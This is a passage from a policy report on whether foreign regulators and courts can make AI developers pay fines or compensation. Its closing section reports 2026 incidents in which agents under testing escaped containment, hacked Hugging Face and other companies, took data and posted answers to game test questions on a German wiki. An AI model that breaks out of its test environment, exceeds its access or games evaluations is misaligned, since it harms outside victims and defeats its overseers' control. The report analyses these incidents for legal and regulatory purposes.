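| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

Compliance Week reported the second French fine. The Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024) reported the Dutch one and adds that four accompanying orders effectively required Clearview to stop operating in the EU. The fines total more than €100 million, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of it. Clearview never formally objected to the Dutch fine and so lost the right to appeal, but its chief legal officer called the decision "unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). Werner's *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection*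 (2024), a company blog post updated in August 2025, reports that the fine was still unpaid in mid-2025 and that a further €5.1 million was accruing.

Clearview has fought in court only in Britain. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator, had no jurisdiction over it. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 but sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine should stand (law firm RPC, *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection*, 2026). Clearview then appealed to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and has not yet ruled.

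*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reconstructs Clearview's argument in the Court of Appeal from its opponent's papers. The argument is partly that Clearview's customers are foreign police forces, whose work lies outside British data protection law. The campaign group Privacy International answers that only governments can claim that protection, not private contractors. A win for the regulator would settle an important point about how far British law reaches, but it would not produce any money by itself, because the lower tribunal must still consider the fine and an American court would probably refuse to enforce it.

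People in the United States who sued Clearview under an Illinois biometric data law did better. The company could not afford to pay them much in cash, so the settlement gave them a 23% stake in it, worth about $52 million. Their claims had some value because an American court could reach all of Clearview's assets. The European fines equal roughly half of the company's value at the settlement's valuation of about $225 million.

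European regulators and activists have also put pressure on Clearview's customers and managers. The Dutch authority threatened "hefty fines" against companies that work with Clearview, according to Fortune (2024), and Biometric Update reports that it wants to hold Clearview's chief executive personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, who might then risk arrest if they travelled to Europe. Threatening local customers would work better against a frontier developer, which would lose a large business in Europe, than against Clearview, which can do without European customers.

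### Ofcom and 4chan

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has had similar trouble under the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires websites with British users to assess the risk of illegal content and keep children away from pornography. 4chan, an American discussion forum with no offices or servers abroad, refused to answer Ofcom's questions. Ofcom fined the forum £20,000 in October 2025, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom added £520,000, most of it for the lack of age checks.

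The forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms had already sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025 to stop it from applying the UK Online Safety Act to them. A federal judge dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because foreign government bodies are generally immune from suits in American courts. He wrote that the forums wanted to use those courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He did not decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines in America, but he noted that American courts generally reject judgments that violate the US Constitution and need not enforce foreign penalties.

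Ofcom has won the lawsuit but still has no obvious way to collect the money. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee on 20 October that if foreign courts stand in the way, at some point "we won't be able to recover that money". 4chan's lawyer quotes her in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026). Ofcom has since renewed its demand for the £520,000, and the lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

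Ofcom's wider record of collecting fines is nearly as poor. Oliver Griffiths, who runs online safety at Ofcom, wrote to a House of Lords committee on 6 October that the regulator had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount imposed. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, says that most of the sites are small and based overseas, and that some had deliberately incorporated in places where company registers reveal little about owners.

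Even unpaid fines can change conduct. Of the nine providers that hadn't paid, four had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing, according to a report of the October hearing quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*. Ofcom (2026) announced in September that one pornography provider had introduced age checks and been fined £730,000 for its earlier failures. Byrne himself counts about 200 American platforms that received orders from Ofcom, of which only four refused, all of them his clients. He is a campaigner, and his figure includes requests for information, which are easy to answer, but it still suggests that most companies would rather comply than break the law in a country whose users they want.

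Ofcom can ask a British court to have a site blocked if the site keeps breaking the rules, but not merely because it hasn't paid a fine. Griffiths would like Parliament to close that gap. For an AI developer, losing access to British users would usually be a more serious threat than a fine.

### Companies with something to lose in Europe

According to Griffiths, it is relatively straightforward for Ofcom to collect a fine from a company with British assets by getting a court order for the debt and sending in bailiffs. The European Commission can also enforce its fines, which will include those under the AI Act, through national courts across the EU.

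Collection rarely requires seizing assets. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google, now also a frontier AI developer, €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Google provided bank guarantees while it appealed. It lost its final appeal in September 2024, seven years after the fine, and soon afterwards paid the full amount owed, about $3 billion.

Other large companies also dispute whether they owe fines and how much, mostly in the courts of the country that fined them. TikTok lost an appeal in August 2026 against a £12.7 million British fine for using the data of more than a million children under 13 (Harris-Davison (2026), in *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine*). Meta told a London court in October that Ofcom had wrongly given itself the power to impose penalties of an "unprecedented level of magnitude" by basing them on worldwide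 revenue, as Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula* reports. Meta, X and TikTok also lost a challenge to Ofcom's demands for data. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that Meta was engaging with the regulator despite having sued it three times, and that X had changed its behaviour (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He has an interest in saying so, but he also said that the three companies had 50 lawyers in court that week against Ofcom's two, which they would hardly pay for if they could ignore the regulator.

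### Suing in the developer's own court

A foreign victim can avoid having to enforce a judgment across borders by suing in California, where a judgment can be enforced directly against the developer's main assets. American procedure also gives victims wide access to company records, and they can hire lawyers who take a share of any money recovered instead of fees. OpenAI already faces suits in California.

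Foreign claimants can have difficulty keeping a case in American courts. Under a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*, a judge may dismiss or suspend a case that a court elsewhere could hear more conveniently. The judge asks whether the foreign court offers an adequate remedy, then weighs the location of witnesses and evidence and each country's interest in the dispute. In 1981, in a case about Scottish victims of a plane crash, the US Supreme Court held that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American claimant's, and that less generous law abroad is normally no reason to keep the case.

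Courts in California apply a similar doctrine. In 1991 the state's supreme court upheld orders suspending claims by Norwegian and Swedish families over heart valves made in California. Courts also left British, French and Italian users of Vioxx to sue in their home countries on this ground. The law professor David Robertson reported in 1987 that fewer than 4% of the dismissed cases he traced had reached trial abroad. Some claimants settled, often for small sums, and others gave up.

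When American judges send a case to a foreign court, they usually make the defendant promise to accept that court's authority. This removes the best argument against enforcing the judgment later, but it doesn't guarantee payment. After a gas leak from a plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, a New York judge sent the victims' claims against the American parent, Union Carbide, to India. He also required the company to agree to pay whatever India's courts awarded, but an appeals court struck out that condition. India had sought more than $3 billion and settled in 1989 for $470 million.

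Courts in New York likewise declined to hear Ecuadorian villagers' claim against Texaco over oil pollution, so the villagers sued in Ecuador. A court there eventually awarded them $9.5 billion against Chevron, which had bought Texaco and had no assets in Ecuador. In 2014 a federal judge in New York found that the villagers' American lawyer had obtained the judgment by fraud and bribery, and barred him from enforcing it in the United States. Chevron has never paid it. The fraud makes this case exceptional, but even without it, the villagers would have had to ask the courts that had declined to hear their claim to enforce the judgment.

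AI cases may be harder to dismiss in favor of a foreign court. The evidence about a plane crash in Scotland was mostly in Scotland, while the records showing why a developer left out a filter, and the engineers who made that decision, are in San Francisco. But the attack and the injury in the Leipzig case happened in Germany, and a Californian judge might apply German law to them, which is a common reason for dismissal.

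How judges strike this balance can substantially affect how much harm developers cause. In the 1981 case the Supreme Court reasoned that trying the claim in America would add little deterrence, because the manufacturers could be sued elsewhere. This is doubtful when claims elsewhere rarely succeed. In the ten-billion-dollar example, foreigners suffer 60% of the harm, but their claims account for only a quarter of φ, the share of harm that the developer expects to pay for. If they could recover 30% of their losses, as the developer's fellow citizens do, φ would rise from 0.16 to 0.30 and expected harm would fall from $625 million to $333 million. That is a larger gain than the European reform achieved by letting Europeans recover 40% of their losses.

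### Pressure from Washington

The US government has tried to deter European enforcement. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital taxes on American companies. That June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada withdrew the tax hours before the first payments were due. In August he threatened further tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

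In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner behind much of the EU's digital legislation. Another, the British campaigner Imran Ahmed, lives in the United States, and the government has tried to deport him. Singh and Raymond (2026), in *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*, report that a federal judge dismissed his challenge in September 2026 for lack of jurisdiction but said he "very well may have valid causes of action".

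Congress is considering two bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act. By Byrne's account, either would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom in Washington and let Americans sue foreign regulators over orders that restrict speech. If either passed, European regulators might hesitate to send orders to a company that could pursue their agency's property in America. The bills target censorship, so they may not cover a fine for failing to test a model's hacking ability, though a developer could argue that what its model writes is speech.

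American pressure has not stopped the European Commission from fining American technology companies. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, Google €2.95 billion that September and X €120 million in December. The Google decision came a few days late, reportedly because the EU's trade commissioner feared American retaliation, and Trump threatened new tariffs once it was announced. The Apple and Meta fines were each under 2% of the legal maximum. That may reflect caution about Washington, but the Commission seldom fines companies close to the maximum. The AI Office received its enforcement powers on schedule in August 2026, although the Digital Omnibus delayed other parts of the AI Act.

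Ofcom is slow too, but its delays can be explained without American threats. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026), the lawyer Graham Smith's account of the British debate, attributes much of the delay to the consultations and legal safeguards built into the Act. Britain is also extending its rules, with a ban on social media for under-16s.

American pressure has probably done more to confine foreign rules to their own territory. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data stored by users worldwide. After American protests it dropped that order and, according to press reports, replaced it with one limited to British users. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned more than a dozen technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or censoring them to satisfy European or British law might break American law. A developer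 considering applying a European content rule worldwide now has a legal reason to apply it only in Europe. American authorities are much less likely to object to a filter against malicious code, since they want it too.

### The chance of collecting

The figures below are estimates of the chance of collecting once a fine or judgment is final.

| Defendant | Regulator's fine | Victim's compensation |
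|---|---|---|
| Large developer with European business | 90–99% | 85–95% |
| Company with no European assets | 0–10% | 20–50% |

Ofcom's 2% and Clearview's apparent zero support the range for fines on companies without European assets. The 20 to 50% for victims is the least certain of the four, because nobody counts the foreign injury judgments taken to American courts. American law favours recognising them, but a company that lost by default is likely to contest jurisdiction, and few lawyers would take on that dispute for a €400,000 judgment. For a claim of a few thousand euros, the chance is close to zero. The same row may apply to a foreign company that releases its model for anyone to download and sells nothing in Europe.

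The high figures for large developers hold only while paying costs less than leaving the market. In the ten-billion-dollar example, European victims would be entitled to at most $1 billion, which a company with Anthropic's present revenue would probably pay to stay in Europe. In the trillion-dollar example, they would be entitled to $100 billion. A developer would abandon its European business rather than pay that, and the victims would have to pursue its assets in America along with everyone else.

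For ordinary claims against the largest developers, collection is not the main weakness of foreign liability. The example gave European victims a one in five chance of winning and collecting. If nine in ten winners collect, the chance of winning is about 22%, and perfect enforcement would raise φ only from 0.16 to about 0.164. But if only three in ten foreign winners could collect, φ would fall to 0.13 and expected harm would rise from $625 million to $750 million. A large developer's European subsidiaries and revenue prevent this, but it could restructure to hold fewer assets there, much as Facebook moved its users' contracts out of Ireland.

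## How AI developers have responded to foreign rules

The largest developers can't easily ignore a European fine or judgment, because they have subsidiaries and customers in Europe. They can avoid some rules by keeping a product out of the European market. If they stay, they can either change the product only where the rule applies or change it everywhere. A clinic in Brazil, for example, benefits only if the developer makes the change worldwide.

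### Models that reached Europe late or never

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, found that the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to their US release.

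The researchers used public sources to find the most likely reason for each of the 68 cases. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The 68 cases seem to count a model twice if it was late in both markets, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 67. If regulation explains the same share of cases in each market, it delayed about 9% of releases in the EU.

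Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video ran into more trouble than text models. The EU had more delays than the UK, although their data protection laws are broadly similar. The researchers point to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to regulators there taking longer to explain how the law applies to language models. Enforcement also explained website tracking better than the wording of the law did.

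Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. This fits the explanation that data protection rules led developers to hold back releases, because Meta wanted to train models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts.

The highest-ranked model has never reached the UK late, and it has reached the EU late only once, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in its web app there 71 days after the American launch. European businesses could build on the model from the first day, so the delay affected only people who wanted to use Anthropic's own app.

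Delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not hold back any publicly released model from either market. The researchers suggest that the companies had become more commercial and better at compliance, and that regulators had clarified the law. Fewer delays weaken a developer's threat to leave. Pfizer could win concessions from Argentina because it was prepared to supply nothing, but a developer that has just launched every public model in Europe will find it harder to convince anyone that another rule would drive it out.

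Euronews (2026) reports that companies often cite the AI Act, data protection law and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, as reasons for launching late in Europe. The GovAI researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any of the 375 releases. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of their data, and the AI Office could not yet enforce them.

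Enforcement of the AI Act began in August 2026, and public reports since then contain no clear case of a developer withholding a model because of it. The closest candidate is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026), a critical blog post, says the model did not reach Europe at all. Its evidence is that OpenAI offered no option to keep customers' data in Europe, which would put off some businesses but is different from withholding the model. OpenAI gave early access to large companies and security partners, so most individual subscribers had to wait wherever they lived. Four months of enforcement is also a short time in which to see an effect.

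Apple has no date for bringing its new Siri AI assistant to iPhones and iPads in the EU, and says that regulators rejected all its proposals under the Digital Markets Act (Stan, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, 2026). The EU blames Apple (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). A company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a delay, so counts of delayed products that rely on companies' own explanations probably overstate the effect of regulation.

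These delays did little to prevent harm like that in Leipzig, because most concerned personal data and an attacker can use an account in another country.

### American export controls

The US government can also keep a model out of Europe. In 2026 American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, according to the GovAI researchers. Fable had been widely available, while Mythos was open only to organisations Anthropic had chosen. The researchers think American national security concerns may now restrict European access more than European regulation does. Anthropic has since put a later version, Fable 5.2, on public sale.

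Developers also restrict access to some models themselves. OpenAI offered GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind only to selected users. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

These restrictions reduce the EU's influence over developers, because it can threaten to exclude a developer only if the developer is free to sell there. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models also apply only when a provider places a model on the European market. If Washington barred the developer in the ten-billion-dollar example from selling its model in Europe, the European rule that would have made it spend another $183 million on safety would no longer apply to the model. Expected harm would stay near $625 million, minus any harm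 European customers would have caused, instead of falling to $100 million.

Export controls may still protect Europeans by limiting who can use a dangerous model. But European governments have no say in who gets access, and their own security experts may be denied it.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access from the country. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was training on their data, had no valid legal ground for the training and did not check users' ages.

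On 11 April 2023, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, offered to suspend its order if OpenAI took nine steps. *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024) sets out these steps, several of which covered only people connecting from Italy. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, after 29 days. *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy's demands* (Paganini, 2023) reproduces the Garante's list of the changes, and OpenAI's own pages provide the remaining details.

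| Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| Public notice about training on personal data | Worldwide |
| Setting that keeps new chats out of training | Worldwide |
| Privacy policy shown before sign-up, and a date of birth required | Ordered for Italy; the Garante's list gives no limit |
| Online form to object to training, open to people who don't use ChatGPT | Europe |
| Ways to have inaccurate personal information erased | European users, by OpenAI's account |
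| Page on which existing users confirmed their age | Italy |
| Later checks of identity documents and selfies | Required by law in some places; OpenAI names only Italy |

The notice told everyone that they could opt out of training, but the Garante described the easy opt-out form as a right for people in Europe. OpenAI announced the worldwide setting three days before the service returned to Italy. OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* does not mention Italy, and it announces a planned subscription for professionals wanting more control over their data. The Garante's pressure probably mattered, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to give the setting to everyone. This fits the evidence from websites, where companies tended to extend rights that cost little to provide or that customers valued.

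OpenAI kept the age checks local to Italy. In September 2023 it told the Garante that Yoti would check users' ages from a document or estimate them from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years. Persona now does the checks in Italy, and OpenAI has deactivated the accounts of Italian users who missed the deadline, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*.

Outside Italy, OpenAI mostly relies on software that guesses whether users are under 18 from their behaviour, such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an adult mistaken for a teenager can then prove their age. OpenAI began introducing this system in January 2026, but European rules delayed it in the EU by some weeks because of "regional requirements", according to Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*.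 Panzer also notes that seven lawsuits in 2025 accused OpenAI of causing psychological harm. Those suits are a likelier reason for the worldwide system than the Italian order, which was almost three years old by then.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. The judgment rested almost entirely on one procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). No other European authority has reached a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Three years of proceedings have therefore cost OpenAI nothing in fines so far, although the threat of losing one national market led it to change ChatGPT within a month. The Italian case added nothing to φ, because the fine would have gone to the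 Italian state even if the court had upheld it.

### Sexualised images made by Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on his social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users posted photographs of real people and told Grok to undress them. At least 23,000 of the resulting images showed sexual abuse of children, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

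X first limited image editing to paying subscribers, but this stopped only free users who sent Grok their request in a public reply. Anyone could still edit images on the desktop site or by pressing on a picture in the app, and nothing changed in Grok's separate app, as TechSpot reported. Several governments demanded information or threatened to suspend the service. On 14 January 2026 X announced broader restrictions, which DW quotes:

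| Restriction | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| The Grok account on X no longer edits photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing | Worldwide, for all users |
| Grok on X no longer generates new images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | Only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" |
| Only paying subscribers can create or edit images | Worldwide |

The second restriction is a geoblock based on where the user appears to be. It covered the UK, among other places. The Washington Times (2026) noted reports that the ban on editing was not yet working the next day.

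X's worldwide ban on editing is hard to credit to any one country. California opened an investigation the day X announced the ban, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, so X faced pressure at home as well as abroad, along with bad publicity. The EU was slower. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), which refers to the EU's law on illegal content and other risks on online platforms, is dated 26 January, twelve days after X announced its changes. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in October.

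X's geoblock is the clearest example of how little a foreign ban may do for people elsewhere. X said it kept the feature wherever it was lawful, so the British rule did not protect women in countries without a similar rule. It did not fully protect British women either, because someone abroad could still generate pictures of them.

The geoblock also makes it easy for X to comply when another country passes a ban, because adding a country to the list takes almost no work. A small or poor country could therefore get this protection by passing its own law, even if it could never have persuaded a developer to retrain a model. The EU's new ban on apps that make sexual images without consent gives X a reason to block at least the most explicit images in 27 more countries. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed new rules or better enforcement of the old ones.

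### Keeping Europeans' posts out of training

European regulators have also changed what developers train on. In June 2024 the Irish data protection authority got Meta to pause its plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and measures to remove identifying details and filter its models' output. In August 2024 the Irish authority took X to court over Grok, and X agreed to permanently stop training on EU users' public posts, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

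Rules on training data are usually hard to confine to Europe, but neither company had to train a second model to do so. The rules concerned whose data went into the model, so X could leave out Europeans' posts, train one model and sell it everywhere. A Brazilian user got the same model but gained no new right over their own posts. Developers could not use this method to confine a rule on what the data contains, such as a ban on training on research into making viruses more contagious.

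### Companies that mention the AI Act

Statistics on company policies seem to show a much wider Brussels effect. The Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the AI Act were headquartered outside the EU, according to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. American companies made up 35% of this foreign group, the largest share of any country. The foundation describes the Brussels effect as visible but not yet broad.

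Only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those frameworks mentioned the Act. That comes to about 205 companies, and about 96 of them, or 3% of the whole sample, were outside the EU. Those 96 are 47% of the companies that cited the Act, but this share is hard to interpret without knowing how many companies in the sample were foreign. If 80% were, for example, an EU company would have been about four and a half times as likely as a foreign one to cite the Act.

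Foreign companies often have to follow the EU AI Act. Hajdari's article first says they have no legal obligation to, but later explains that the Act applies to them if people in the EU use their AI systems. An American software company that mentions the Act may only be obeying it in Europe, which would not be an example of the de facto Brussels effect.

Even a company that adopts the Act's language worldwide may not have changed its products. UNESCO's data on corporate AI governance come from public disclosures and survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, so they show what companies write about themselves. Only 12.4% of the companies require a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it. Thomson Reuters reports from the same project that 72% do not assess their AI's impact.

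Foreign companies that cite the EU AI Act do better than EU companies on basics such as board oversight. That may be because well-organised companies are more likely both to supervise AI and to write about European law. Most companies in the sample use AI that others have built, and their written policies do not change how frontier developers train their models. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, welcomes the findings but warns that "Influence is not the same as impact", and notes that some American firms have responded to European rules by redesigning only their European services.

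Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that in early 2026 some developers had published only a paragraph or two of the training-data summary that the AI Act requires. The Commission could not yet penalise them at the time. If developers treat a binding duty that way, a voluntary mention of the Act in a corporate policy is weak evidence of a safer product.

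### The layers that have changed so far

Foreign rules have changed the outer layers of AI services much more than the models inside them.

| Layer | Change | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Developers delayed or withheld some models | Mostly the EU, less often the UK |
| Notices and documents | OpenAI explained its training; summaries under the AI Act stayed thin | Partly worldwide |
| User settings and rights | OpenAI added a privacy setting and forms for objecting | Setting worldwide, forms in Europe |
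| Account checks | OpenAI checked identity documents | Italy |
| Filters on output | X restricted Grok's images | Editing worldwide, generation only where illegal |
| Training data | Meta paused and X stopped using Europeans' posts | Europeans' data only |
| Trained behaviour | No clear public case | None known |

The Code of Practice may have influenced how developers test models and manage risk, but outsiders can't see that influence as easily as they can see a blocked feature.

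For filters and settings, the two episodes are consistent with the estimate from data protection that 10 to 40% of a European improvement reaches people elsewhere. They don't justify raising the best guess of 20%, because the changes that went worldwide were cheap, popular with customers or also demanded at home. The Leipzig filter is expensive to run and annoys legitimate users, so it resembles Grok's geoblocked feature more than OpenAI's privacy setting.

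No foreign rule has yet clearly led a developer to train a safeguard into a model, so the higher estimate of how far such safeguards would spread, 60 to 90%, remains untested. For the ten-billion-dollar example, the record up to December 2026 therefore supports the estimate that a European reform prevents about $61 million of expected harm, not $136 million.

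## Harm abroad from models still in testing: the 2026 incidents

The foreign rules that changed ChatGPT and Grok applied to services that people were already using. In the summer of 2026, AI models that developers were still testing entered other organisations' computer systems. No customer was involved, so the incidents test whether foreign law applies to a developer when a model it has not yet sold causes harm.

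### What the models did

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the attack had come from its own agents during an internal evaluation. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased OpenAI model, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to Foo's Reuters article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

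California later sued OpenAI, alleging that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). Foreign victims on the state's list include DSEwiki, a German site, and Australian government websites from which agents took data (Stanciuc 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit, partly to swap answers to test questions (Deccan Chronicle, *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*).

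Unlike the Leipzig attack, these incidents needed neither a criminal nor a subscription, so a filter on customers' requests would have made no difference. The relevant safeguard is containment, which means keeping a model under test away from other people's systems. California alleges that OpenAI, while experimenting with new models, deliberately leaves out or removes the protections that its public models have. If so, outsiders depend almost entirely on containment.

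### Two readings of the research exemption

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before the developer places them on the market or puts them into service, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The definition of general-purpose AI models in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU as part of its business. It puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for first use in the EU, or starts using the system there itself, for the intended purpose.

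Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act plainly doesn't cover development and testing. He told Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes from a test as one put into service, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks incidents with AI agents. The Act's wording mostly supports him, since OpenAI has described the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack as an internal research model that it never released. The exception for real-world testing also fits badly, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial to gather data and check that a system meets the rules, and OpenAI had not planned a trial on Hugging Face. Still, it is unclear how the exception applies when a model leaves a supposedly contained test and affects real systems, as MLex (2026) notes.

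The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An official told Euronews anonymously that the AI Office won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Hugging Face attack affected customers in the EU, and the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory. That comparison is a reason to end a research exemption when outsiders get hurt, but Article 2(8) doesn't contain that limit. The exemption depends on whether the developer has placed the model on the market, and an attack on a European company doesn't do that.

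Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. The article's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers those that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. The word "development" would add little if risks from testing never counted. The two articles could be reconciled if the exemption protects a developer during the tests, but the AI Office may examine how safely the developer tested the model once it goes on sale. A model that never goes on sale would then stay outside the Act.

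The case against OpenAI is easier to make for GPT-5.6 Sol. Arnold and Llerena describe only the other model as unreleased, and Article 2(8) exempts only testing before a model reaches the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI owed the usual duties for it even while testing it further. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The case would be harder to make for an escape that involved only unreleased models.

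Article 55 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident and later filed a report on the German wiki. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But nobody has shown measurable harm to the wiki, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The report doesn't settle the legal dispute, because the Commission does not treat reporting as an admission of wrongdoing.

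Legislators could narrow the exemption, but that might burden people who pose little danger. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish code and models with their papers may already be liable under the Act, because publishing on a platform such as GitHub can end the exemption. The current rule therefore risks covering a doctoral student who shares a small model but not a company that tests a dangerous one in private. An exemption based on what a model can do would separate these cases better than one based on whether anyone has released it.

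### What the Commission has done

The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions under Article 55 for providers of the most capable models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). A Commission spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*). The requests were therefore a general check on the industry and not limited to the incidents.

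On 9 October, Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise on the Act, that the first requests covered three topics, one of which was security, including whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot leave. On 14 October she said in Dublin that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules" (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Euronews reported the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those that had received requests, and that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient.

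In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Where the EU was affected matters to the legal dispute because the Commission's reading depends on an effect in Europe.

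Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was "currently assessing" the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December the Commission had opened no formal proceedings and made no finding against either company.

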